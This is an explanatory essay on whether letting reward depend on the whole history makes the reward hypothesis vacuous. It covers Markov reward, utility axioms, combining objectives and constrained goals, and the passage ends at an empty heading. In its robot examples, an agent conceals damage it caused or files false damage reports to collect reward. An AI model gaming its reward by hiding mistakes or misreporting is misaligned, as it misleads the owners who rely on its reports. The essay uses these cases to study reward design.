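# Does history-dependent reward make the reward hypothesis vacuous or impractical?

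## What is the reward hypothesis, and what does it mean for reward to depend on history?

The reward hypothesis is the claim that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number, called the reward. It comes from Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies systems which learn by trial and error. Critics object that one number cannot adequately represent a goal with several parts, such as finishing a job while following rules of conduct. A defender can answer that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, not only on what is happening now. This answer invites the complaints that it makes the hypothesis impossible to refute and that nobody could write such a reward without first deciding how to trade off the job against the rules.

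### Agents, environments and histories

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) counts even a robot's body, including its cameras and motors, as part of the environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and responds with an action, such as a command to an arm. The environment then produces the next observation.

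The history is the sequence of observations and actions the agent has gone through so far. In the notation of Silver and colleagues, the history at step t is Hₜ = O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ, where O stands for an observation and A for an action. A policy is a rule that selects an action, or a probability for each action, given the history. Some policies need very little of the history, such as a thermostat's, which uses only the current temperature. A chatbot needs more. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who answers "yes", where the system can tell what the user has agreed to only from the earlier conversation.

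Reward is a number the agent receives at each step. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned to play Go by trial and error, received 0 after every move until the last, and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The agent maximises cumulative reward, which can be a plain sum, an average per step, or a discounted sum in which later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 three steps from now adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, to the total.

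The environment and the policy can both be random, so the same policy may lead to many histories. The agent therefore maximises the expected total reward, which is the average over these histories weighted by their probabilities. A policy that earns 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing has an expected total of 8, so it ranks above a policy that earns 7 for certain.

### Two hypotheses about reward

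The reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected cumulative sum of a scalar (single-number) signal that the agent receives. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) credits the hypothesis to Sutton (2004) and the computer scientist Michael Littman (2017). *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among three assumptions that have shaped the whole field.

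Sutton's informal wording, that goals "can be well thought of" in this way, leaves open what counts as thinking of a goal well. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, or between gambles on histories, and say that a reward expresses the goal if it ranks policies in the same order as those preferences do. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that every goal can be expressed by some reward. They also explain why this matters to people who build AI. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If he was right, and every goal can be expressed by a reward, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

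In 2021, Silver, Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed a different claim, the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which says that we can explain an agent's intelligence and related abilities as means of maximising reward in its environment. Their main example is a squirrel that acts to reduce its hunger. To do that well in a real forest, the squirrel must recognise good nuts, plan where to bury them, remember the places and deceive rivals who might steal them. Nobody has to set perception, memory or social skill as separate goals, because getting food requires all of them. Silver and his colleagues expect even very simple rewards to produce such a range of abilities. An agent that received a reward of +1 for each round pebble it collected might, in a rich enough world, learn about tides, persuade people to help and found a company that collects pebbles. They conclude that powerful reinforcement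 learning agents could be a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can pursue many kinds of goal in many settings.

In a footnote, Silver and colleagues distinguish their reward-is-enough hypothesis from the reward hypothesis, which concerns the goals a reward can represent. Their own hypothesis is about which abilities arise, without anyone asking for them, from the pursuit of one such reward. They grant that a reward can be specially chosen to encode any behaviour, but they intend their claim about abilities to be much stronger than that.

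A person could accept either hypothesis and reject the other. Even if some reward exists for every goal, maximising a reward might not produce language or social intelligence; perhaps those abilities need a kind of training that reward does not provide. Likewise, even if hunger explains everything a squirrel can do, there might be some human purpose for which no reward ranks the options correctly, such as one that involves justice and mercy with no settled way to weigh one against the other. An argument about history-dependent reward concerns what reward can express, so it bears directly on the reward hypothesis. It bears on the reward-is-enough hypothesis only indirectly, by affecting which rewards that hypothesis's defenders may appeal to.

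### Markov reward and history-dependent reward

A Markov reward depends only on the latest state or observation and action. A state describes the agent's current situation. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) contrasts Markov reward with reward that depends on the full history of interaction. Kar and colleagues write this more general kind as a function of every observation and action up to the present step. The output is still one number per step, and the agent still maximises the expected total.

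Silver and colleagues also describe a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness, and a small addition to this example shows the difference. Suppose the owners add a norm, a requirement on how the robot behaves while doing its job. If it breaks a glass, it must tell them before the evening ends. Late that evening, the kitchen is spotless. The robot's camera shows the same picture whether it broke nothing all day or broke a glass, threw away the pieces and didn't tell the owners. A reward that depends only on this picture and the robot's latest action must be the same in both cases.

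A history-dependent reward can subtract 6 points at the end of the evening if the record contains a breakage with no report after it, so a false report earns nothing. Without history-dependent reward, a designer might subtract 6 points when the robot breaks something and add 6 when it reports a breakage, but the robot could then earn 6 points at any time by reporting a breakage that never happened.

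Whether a reward is Markov, however, depends on what the state contains. If a note of whether there is an unreported breakage is added to the camera picture, the penalty depends only on the current state. Adding a record of relevant past events to the state is called state augmentation, and it turns a history-dependent reward into a Markov one. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a systematic way to do this. A reward machine is a small automaton that stores just enough information about the past to make a history-dependent reward Markov. In the paper's mining example, the machine gives a reward of 1 at the end if the agent collected gold earlier and 1.1 if it collected platinum.

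Abel and colleagues showed that, if the state is left unchanged, a designer who has sorted policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones cannot always find a Markov reward that gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. Researchers still favour Markov reward. Abel and Ho attribute this largely to computation, since Markov reward suits dynamic programming, a family of methods that break a long decision problem into single steps. A result about "reward" in this literature is therefore often about Markov reward only, and it may not hold for reward that depends on history.

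### What the definitions in *Reward is enough* allow

Silver and colleagues define the environment as a system that determines the next observation from the whole history, the latest action and, possibly, a source of randomness. They write this as Oₜ₊₁ = ε(Hₜ, Aₜ, ηₜ), where ε is the environment and η the randomness. Their table of the kinds of environment this definition covers includes environments that change depending on what has happened before, and elsewhere they mention a jammed door that opens only on the nth attempt.

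They then define a reward as "a special scalar observation" that a reward signal in the environment emits at every time step. Under these definitions, the environment may compute reward from the whole history, not just the latest step, because reward is an observation and the environment may compute observations that way.

This is an interpretation of the definitions, since Silver and colleagues do not discuss history-dependent reward by name or give a separate formula for how the environment produces reward. Some of their examples fit this interpretation better than they fit Markov reward. They allow people to supply reward through delayed questionnaires and surveys, and a customer who fills in a survey on Friday is usually rating the whole week rather than its final moment. They also say that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse preferences. Someone who is risk-averse about a total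 values each additional point less as the total grows, so the value of the next point depends on how many came before.

### How the dispute runs

In July 2021, two months after *Reward is enough* appeared, Herbert Roitblat called its thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021). The objection that leads to history-dependent reward is a different one. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) do not dispute that agents maximise reward, but they deny that the reward can be a single number. An animal has to deal with hunger, thirst, pain and the norms of its group, and these conflict. They argue that an agent with a scalar reward must either maximise one objective and ignore the rest or maximise some combination that somebody has fixed in advance. They prefer a vector reward, which has a separate number for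 each objective. Sutton disagrees. According to Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, he told them after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

Silver and colleagues said that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums miss some of the best compromises. Suppose the kitchen robot earns two scores each evening, one for cleaning and one for courtesy to the household. If it cleans straight through the family's dinner, it scores 10 for cleaning and 0 for courtesy. If it stays out of the way and does no work, it scores 0 and 10. If it waits until dinner is over and then cleans what it can, it scores 4 and 4, and this is what the owners want. If cleaning has a weight between 0 and 1 and courtesy has the remainder, the compromise always scores 4, but the better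 of the two extremes scores at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the robot wait.

A history-dependent reward can keep a running total for each score, give nothing during the evening, and at the end give the cleaning total if courtesy has reached 3 and zero otherwise. The two extremes now get zero and the compromise gets 4. The rule that combines the two totals into one number is called a scalarisation function. Here it is non-linear, but the reward is still scalar. Vamplew and colleagues, who are among the critics, describe a reward of this kind, with a threshold on one objective and a single reward at the end, though they expect an agent to learn slowly from such an infrequent signal.

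The appeal to history answers only part of the objection. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) grants that having many drives does not by itself defeat the reward hypothesis, because the state can account for how the drives' weights change with context. The paper's remaining counterexamples are goals that require an average across possible outcomes to reach some minimum, and a longer memory does not obviously help with those. Even where the appeal to history succeeds, it faces two further objections.

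The vacuity objection is that if reward can be any function of histories, then every goal and every behaviour will fit some reward. No goal we could describe or behaviour we could observe would then count against the reward hypothesis or the claim that reward is enough.

The relocation objection is that a designer can write a reward over whole histories only if they already know how much of the task to give up for the norm, and in which circumstances. That knowledge is the preference the reward was meant to specify, so letting reward depend on history moves the problem without solving it.

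## How can a preference over histories be turned into a scalar reward?

Bowling and colleagues build a history-dependent reward from a person's preferences between gambles on histories. If those preferences meet four conditions, they can be represented by giving each history a number, called its utility. The reward for each step is then the change in utility that the step brings about.

Consider a courier robot that carries a parcel to a reception desk. It can take a shortcut and damage a door on the way (K), or go the long way and damage nothing (L). At the desk, it can report damage (R) or stay silent (N). The desk looks the same to the robot either way. If the robot damages the door, its owner wants to know. If it doesn't, a report is false and sends somebody to inspect a sound door. The owner's utilities are:

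| History | What the robot does | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| LN | Goes the long way and stays silent | 1 |
| KR | Damages the door and reports it | 0.6 |
| LR | Goes the long way and makes a false report | 0.4 |
| KN | Damages the door and stays silent | 0 |

### From preferences to utilities

These numbers describe choices the owner would make. Suppose the owner can have KR for certain, or a gamble that gives LN with probability p and KN otherwise. The owner takes the gamble when p is close to 1 and takes KR when p is close to 0. A utility of 0.6 for KR means the owner is indifferent between the two options when p is 0.6.

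The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found conditions under which such numbers exist. Let A, B and C be gambles on histories, where a single history counts as a gamble with only one outcome. Let pA + (1 − p)C be the gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are:

- Completeness: for any A and B, the owner likes A at least as much as B, or B at least as much as A, or both.
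- Transitivity: if the owner likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then the owner likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: the owner likes A at least as much as B if and only if, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1, the owner likes pA + (1 − p)C at least as much as pB + (1 − p)C.
- Continuity: if the owner likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then for some p the owner is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.

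Continuity guarantees a break-even probability like the 0.6 for KR. Independence makes a gamble worth the average of its outcomes. Suppose the owner has an even chance of KR or LN. The owner is indifferent between KR and a 60% chance of LN with KN otherwise, so by independence we can replace KR with that gamble. This gives LN with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.8 and KN with probability 0.2. The original gamble therefore has a utility of 0.8, the average of 0.6 for KR and 1 for LN.

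Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks all gambles in the same order as the preferences. Goals that violate independence or continuity therefore have no such function. The zero point and unit of u are arbitrary, as with temperature, so the goal's owner may assign a utility of 0 to the empty history, in which nothing has happened yet.

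Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, starts from preferences over what might happen from a given state onward, rather than preferences over histories. Pitis doubts that preferences over histories should satisfy independence without further assumptions, because people often judge what happened by what could have happened instead. For example, the courier's owner might forgive a damaged door if the long way was closed that day. The history could include the robot's view of a "closed" sign, and the owner could then assign damage a different utility when the sign was there. This doesn't work when the missed alternative left no trace in anything the robot or owner observed.

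### From utilities to rewards

A transition is one observation together with the action that follows it. Let h be the history so far, t the next transition and h·t the history with t added at the end. Bowling and colleagues define the reward as

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

For a history of three transitions, with ε for the empty history, the total reward is

[u(t₁) − u(ε)] + [u(t₁t₂) − u(t₁)] + [u(t₁t₂t₃) − u(t₁t₂)] = u(t₁t₂t₃) − u(ε).

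The sum telescopes for a history of any length: each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the last utility minus the first. Since the first is u(ε) = 0, the total reward for a history equals its utility. A policy's expected total reward therefore equals its expected utility, so the reward ranks policies exactly as the owner does.

To apply this to the courier, we also need utilities for the unfinished histories K and L. Let both be 0. The rewards are then:

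| Step | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| K at the start | u(K) − u(ε) = 0 − 0 | 0 |
| L at the start | u(L) − u(ε) = 0 − 0 | 0 |
| R after K | u(KR) − u(K) = 0.6 − 0 | 0.6 |
| N after K | u(KN) − u(K) = 0 − 0 | 0 |
| R after L | u(LR) − u(L) = 0.4 − 0 | 0.4 |
| N after L | u(LN) − u(L) = 1 − 0 | 1 |

The utilities of unfinished histories affect when the robot receives reward, but not the total. If u(K) were −0.5, the robot would lose 0.5 for taking the shortcut, then gain 1.1 for reporting the damage or 0.5 for staying silent. The totals would still be 0.6 and 0.

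The construction also ensures that a plan that was best at the start remains best as the robot carries it out. After any history h, the remaining reward is the utility of the finished history minus u(h), and nothing the robot does next can change u(h).

Bowling and colleagues write that, given the four axioms, the reward hypothesis "trivially" holds. They add that an agent generally can't compute the resulting reward from its latest observation alone. Computing it can require a complete record of the past, so an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to do it. Bowling and colleagues therefore ask what else must be true of a goal for a Markov reward to express it.

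### Why no Markov reward works for the courier

Since the desk looks the same after either route, a Markov reward has one value for reporting there, r(R), and one for staying silent, r(N). Let r(K) and r(L) be the rewards for the two routes. Bowling and colleagues also let the discount depend on the transition, so let γ(K) and γ(L), each between 0 and 1, be the factors that multiply later rewards after each route.

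If the robot takes the shortcut, its total reward is r(K) + γ(K)r(R) if it reports and r(K) + γ(K)r(N) if it stays silent. The owner prefers KR to KN, so the first total must be larger. Subtracting the second total from the first cancels r(K) and leaves γ(K)[r(R) − r(N)] > 0. Since γ(K) can't be negative, r(R) must be greater than r(N).

If the robot goes the long way, the owner prefers LN to LR. By the same steps, γ(L)[r(N) − r(R)] > 0, so r(N) must be greater than r(R). The two requirements contradict each other, so no Markov reward expresses the owner's preferences. A heavy penalty for the shortcut doesn't help, because it lowers KR and KN by the same amount.

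A Markov reward can still give the owner's favourite history, LN, the highest total, for example if the robot earns 1 for going the long way and 1 for staying silent. Problems arise when the robot can't always go the long way. Suppose the long way is closed one day in ten, and the robot has to take the shortcut. If it reports damage on those days and stays silent on the others, its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, compared with 0.9 if it always stays silent.

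But no Markov reward makes the owner's preferred policy, honest reporting, earn more than both always staying silent and always reporting damage. If the reward is higher for silence, the robot does at least as well by always staying silent. If it is higher for a report, the robot does at least as well by always reporting damage, even when there is none. If the two rewards are equal, honest reporting earns no more than concealment.

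### The fifth axiom

The owner's preferences follow expected utility, so they satisfy all four axioms. But they lack a property that Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, which concerns the effect of putting the same transition in front of two different futures.

Let t·A be the gamble A with transition t added at the beginning. The axiom requires that, for each t, there is a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that for all A and B the owner is indifferent between these two gambles:

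- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise.

When γ(t) is 1, each gamble gives an even chance of A or B and includes t half the time. The gambles differ only in whether A or B comes after t, and under the axiom, the owner is indifferent between them.

In terms of utilities, the axiom becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

An earlier transition can therefore shrink or remove the difference in value between two futures, but it cannot reverse which is better.

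The Markov reward theorem, the main result of *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with u(ε) = 0.

To prove the theorem, let r(t) be the utility of the history containing only t. If A is any history h and B is the empty history, the axiom's equation becomes u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), which is the formula in the theorem. Conversely, if utilities have this form, subtracting u(t·B) from u(t·A) cancels r(t) and leaves the axiom's equation.

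Applying the formula repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives

u(t₁t₂t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃),

which is a discounted sum of rewards. The discount comes from the preferences and is not a separate choice. If γ is always 1, the agent maximises a plain sum. If it is always 0.9, later rewards count for less in the usual way, and a γ of 0 marks the end of an episode.

In the courier example, let A be a report at the desk (R) and B be silence there (N). When the shortcut (K) comes first, the axiom gives 0.6 − 0 = γ(K)[u(R) − u(N)], so u(R) must exceed u(N). When the long way (L) comes first, it gives 0.4 − 1 = γ(L)[u(R) − u(N)], so u(N) must exceed u(R). We never assigned values to u(R) and u(N), the utilities of a report and of silence with no route before them, but no values could satisfy both equations.

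Discounts greater than 1 wouldn't help either. Bowling and colleagues relate their axiom to Memoryless, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proposed in 2022. Under Memoryless, a person prefers A to B exactly when they prefer t·A to t·B. If γ(t) can be any positive number, the two axioms are equivalent, given the other four. The courier's owner violates Memoryless because the better act at the desk depends on what the robot did on the way there.

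### Adding the missing memory

The courier needs to remember only one bit, which is 1 if the robot damaged the door and 0 if it did not. Adding this bit to the state splits the desk state in two. With damage, the reward is 0.6 for a report and 0 for silence. Without damage, it is 0.4 for a report and 1 for silence. These are the same rewards as before, but the added bit makes them Markov. The contradiction disappears because a report with damage and a report without damage are now different transitions, which can have different rewards.

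Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who observes more than the agent does and sends it rewards, in which case the fifth axiom need only hold for what the designer observes. The owner could therefore keep the bit and reward the robot correctly. But the robot must also remember which route it took, because if it chose its action only from its view of the desk, it could not behave differently after the two routes, however accurate the rewards were.

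The courier is a version of an example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues. An agent passes through two states with the same two actions in each, and a policy is acceptable if it chooses a different action in each state. If a Markov reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, both actions must be optimal in each state, so the two policies that repeat an action are also optimal. Similarly, no Markov reward captures the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid when the state records only the agent's position.

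Abel and his colleagues found such tasks, which no Markov reward can express, in nearly every setting they tried. They drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, for small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. The share of sets with a Markov reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and his colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable Markov reward or shows that none exists. A designer could use it to learn that a state leaves out something the task depends on.

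*Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) deals with such cases by constructing a new state. Bowling and colleagues report that this simple procedure resolves the two-state example. They also describe that paper's reward bundle, which, like a reward machine, is an automaton that defines an otherwise non-Markov reward. For the two-state task, it could record the agent's first action and give a reward of 1 if the second is different. For the grid, it could record the first direction and reward every later move in that direction.

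Bowling and colleagues suggest that their fifth axiom could cover every preference a reward bundle can express if it applied only to sequences the machine can produce. For the courier, this restriction would exclude a delivery that goes the long way and still arrives at the desk with the damage bit set to 1.

Many everyday rewards need as little memory as the courier's. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. One bit can record whether a request is outstanding. A reward for serving food only if the robot's hands are still clean from an earlier wash also takes one bit. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes an algorithm that determines what to add to the state when a designer writes the reward conditions in temporal logic, a formal language for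 statements about the order of events. Other goals may need much more memory.

### Objectives that discount the future differently

So far, the need for memory has come from a norm about reporting damage or from tasks that link one action to another. Pitis shows that it can also come from combining objectives that are each Markov.

In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns 0.5 on the play objective, which has a discount of 0.5 per day. A day of work earns 0.3 on the work objective, which has a discount of 0.9. Adding the values of the two objectives gives:

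| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the next day, the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

These values show the same kind of reversal as the courier's. Playing for one day and then working has a value of 3.20, which is higher than the 3.00 for working from the start. If we add a day of play to the start of both plans, the order reverses, because two days of play followed by work has a value of 3.18, and one day of play followed by work has a value of 3.20.

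Pitis proves that if preferences ignore the past, no method of combining objectives meets all of the following conditions. Each objective, and the combination of them, must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and be dynamically consistent, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions agree with tomorrow's preferences. The method must work for any objectives that meet these requirements, and every objective must have some influence on the result. If every objective is indifferent between two options, the combination must be indifferent too.

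The proof uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, with fixed weights. Suppose two plans are equally good for play but differ for work. A one-day delay multiplies the difference between them by 0.9, so the combined discount must be 0.9. If two plans are equally good for work but differ for play, the same reasoning gives a combined discount of 0.5, so no single discount fits both cases. When all the objectives have the same discount, this conflict doesn't arise and a Markov reward is possible.

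Pitis's solution is to let the weights depend on history. After each day, the weight of each objective is multiplied by that objective's own discount. If the combined reward has no further discount, the agent faces these rewards:

| Day | Reward for play | Reward for work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.243 |

The agent now plays on the first day and works every day after, for a total of 3.20. Tracking the weights adds only one number per objective to the state, however long the history gets.

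This result helps defenders of the reward hypothesis because it gives a reason for history-dependent reward that is independent of the need to answer critics. A household robot that serves two people may face the same problem if one is more patient than the other. But the argument relies on dynamic consistency, and Pitis argues against requiring it over long periods, since the preferences held on the first day would then determine what the agent does on every later day.

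Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the influence of past preferences gradually fades. In one calculation, the agent's preference shifts over ten days from daily play to occasional play. If early preferences never fade, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by its first-day preferences. If they keep 90% of their influence at each step, the agent plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. This plan is worth 3.105 by the same first-day preferences, so later preferences gain some influence with only a small loss in first-day value.

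The mathematics also does not determine the discount for the combined reward. Pitis mentions several ways to choose it, such as taking the highest discount among the objectives, but calls the choice a normative question and does not answer it.

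## Are there goals that no scalar reward can express, even if it depends on the whole history?

Some goals cannot be expressed by any scalar reward, even one that depends on the whole history. A policy's expected reward is an average over the histories it may produce. A designer can choose any utilities for those histories but cannot change the averaging, so no reward can express a goal that ranks policies in a way no such average reproduces. The reward hypothesis is therefore not vacuous, as long as the history contains only what the agent observes and does.

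### Limits on the probability of a breach

Suppose a delivery robot has two policies: a careful one that earns 5 points for the task and never breaches a norm, and a risky one that earns 10 points and always breaches it. The owner wants as many points as possible but accepts a breach in at most 10% of runs. If the robot picks the risky policy with probability p at the start of each run, it earns 5 + 5p points on average and breaches the norm with probability p. The best choice within the limit is p = 0.1, which earns 5.5 points on average.

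Suppose a history-dependent reward gives the careful policy an expected total of a and the risky policy b. The mixture then earns (1 − p)a + pb. If a is larger, p = 0 is best, and if b is larger, p = 1 is best. If they are equal, every mixture earns the same, so no reward makes p = 0.1 the only optimum. For example, a penalty of 5 for each breach brings the risky policy down to 5 points, and the robot then has no reason to prefer the owner's mixture to a breach on every run. Letting the reward depend on the whole history doesn't help, because the history of one run shows only whether a breach occurred in it, not how often the robot would breach the norm in other runs.

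*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* applies this point to an animal that must gather food while keeping its risk within a budget. The animal's only optimal policy may be random, such as foraging half the time, whereas any scalar reward has an optimal policy that isn't random. The paper's connection between such budgets and the body's lethal limits is weaker. If an animal dies when its temperature passes a certain point, the history shows whether that happened, so the reward can be set to zero for every history in which it did. The difficulty arises only when the limit is on the *probability* of overheating.

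The owner could limit the number of breaches instead. Over 100 days, the reward could equal the total task points if there were 10 breaches or fewer, and zero otherwise. The robot then takes the risk on exactly 10 days and earns 550 points, or 5.5 a day. But this is a different goal, because a robot that takes the risk each day with an independent probability of 0.1 always stays within the original limit, yet exceeds 10 breaches in about 42% of 100-day periods. Also, an owner who will run the robot only once has no long history in which to count breaches.

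Problems with goals like the owner's are called constrained Markov decision processes. In these, the agent maximises one expected total while keeping others within limits. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can violate independence, the axiom that mixing two gambles equally with a third must not change which of the two is preferred. In their example, an agent goes left (L) or right (R) twice. It must maximise its expected task score while keeping its expected second score at 0 or above.

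| History | Task score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

An even gamble between RL and RR has an expected second score of 0, so it meets the limit and beats LL, which does not. Mixing each option with an equal chance of RR reverses this order. The gamble becomes a 25% chance of RL and a 75% chance of RR, with an expected task score of 0.25. LL becomes an even gamble between LL and RR, which meets the limit and has a higher expected task score of 0.5.

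Bowling and colleagues' matching example for continuity contains a slip. It treats RR as breaking the limit, but RR has a second score of 1, which their independence example relies on. The example works if LR replaces RR as the worst option. The best option is then an even gamble between RL and RR, the middle option is an even gamble between LR and RR, and the worst is LR for certain. Any mixture of the best and worst options breaks the limit, however small the chance of the worst, so it ranks below the middle option. The best option on its own ranks above the middle option. Continuity therefore fails, because no probability of getting the best rather than the worst is exactly as good as the middle option.

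For readers who think independence asks too much of a goal, Bowling and colleagues offer a weaker requirement, sequential consistency, which they think is much harder to reject. It requires that what is best after a given history not depend on whether that history was certain or only one of several possibilities. Limits on probability violate this too. Suppose the risky route is open on only 10% of days. The robot should then take it whenever it is open, since this produces a breach on exactly 10% of days. If the route is open every day, the robot should take it only one time in ten. So what the robot should do when it finds the route open depends on how likely the route was to be closed. This looks irrational for a single robot, but less strange for a regulator who sets a maximum failure rate for a fleet and has to care about the other cases.

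### Combining objectives before or after averaging

The same division runs through goals with several objectives. Let G be the list of totals that one history earns, one for each objective, and let f be the scalarisation function that combines them. There are two ways to evaluate a policy:

- The expected scalarised return, E[f(G)], combines the totals within each history and then averages.
- The scalarised expected return, f(E[G]), averages each total across histories and then combines the averages.

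A history-dependent reward can always express the expected scalarised return, because f(G) is a number for each history. It generally cannot express the scalarised expected return, which depends on averages over histories that cannot be computed from any single history. If f is a weighted sum, the two objectives are the same.

They can differ sharply when f is not a weighted sum. For example, f could be the lower of the kitchen robot's separate scores for cleaning and courtesy.

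| Policy | Cleaning, courtesy | Expected scalarised return | Scalarised expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean through dinner | 10, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay out of the way | 0, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then clean | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between cleaning through dinner and staying away | 10, 0 or 0, 10 | 0 | 5 |

The scalarised expected return ranks the coin toss above both cleaning through dinner and staying away. No reward can produce this ranking, because the coin toss's expected return is the average of theirs, and an average cannot exceed both. A family that minds every ruined dinner wants to maximise the expected scalarised return, which a reward can express. A hospital manager who answers for average waiting times and average costs may want to maximise the scalarised expected return instead.

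Risk aversion about a total can also be written as an expected scalarised return. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of preferring a reliable 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. If utility is the square root of the total, the reliable option is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. A history-dependent reward can give the robot, at each step, the increase in the square root of its running total.

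Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all possible trajectories in the same order, and the discount is at least 0.5, then one total is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. A Markov reward therefore cannot express the square root of another Markov reward's total, or the other standard risk-averse utilities. The theorem doesn't carry over to history-dependent reward, and an exception that Skalse and Abate mention shows why. In a tree-shaped environment, a Markov reward can transform the total in any way, because each state has only one path leading to it and so already records the history.

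Even a reward that depends on the whole history cannot express other kinds of risk aversion. Suppose the owner scores a policy by its average points minus the variance. A guaranteed 2 points scores 2, and a guaranteed 0 points scores 0. A 25% chance of 2 points, with 0 points otherwise, has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75, so it scores −0.25. The owner therefore prefers 2 points to 0 but prefers a guaranteed 0 to a 25% chance of 2, which violates independence.

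Bowling and colleagues discuss a variance penalty in which the agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If the penalty is heavy, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the difficulty of expressing this goal as a reward to their fifth axiom and say that a larger state overcomes it. With a larger state, a reward can pick out this policy, but it still cannot reproduce every ranking that a variance penalty gives. However, such a penalty can rank a free chance of 2 points below nothing, so it is not a very persuasive counterexample.

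### Absolute priority for a norm

Some norms seem to take absolute priority over the task. Suppose an owner ranks policies by how likely they are to breach such a norm, and uses the task score, which runs from 0 to 10, only to break ties. This goal is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order.

A designer might try a reward equal to the task points minus a penalty M for a breach. To lower the probability of a breach by d, the robot may have to give up as much as 10 points, so M × d must exceed 10. If the smallest difference in breach probability between any two policies is 0.01, M must exceed 10 / 0.01 = 1,000. If the robot then gets a new option that raises the probability by only 0.005, a penalty just above 1,000 lowers its expected reward by only about 5 points, so it will take the extra risk to gain 10. If the differences can be arbitrarily small, no finite penalty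 is large enough.

More elaborate rewards also fail, because the goal violates continuity. Consider three outcomes, ranked from best to worst: 10 points with no breach, 0 points with no breach, and a certain breach. Any gamble between the best and the worst that includes some chance of a breach ranks below the middle outcome, so no probability makes the gamble and the middle outcome equally good. Bowling and colleagues note that Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 to obtain utilities with more than one dimension. This gives supporters of vector reward a clear case.

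But the owner may need less than a full ranking. If the robot has only finitely many policies that don't involve chance, there is a smallest difference between them, and a large enough penalty makes the owner's favourite policy optimal. Skalse and Abate ask for the full ranking because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, and Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) give the same reason in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. A reward that makes the right policy optimal may still misrank the policies that training produces.

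Few people probably hold such goals, also. A robot that gave absolute priority to never damaging a door would stay in its dock forever if leaving carried a one-in-a-billion chance of damage. Most owners who call such a rule absolute would send the robot out anyway, so their preferences satisfy continuity.

### Goals that leave options unranked

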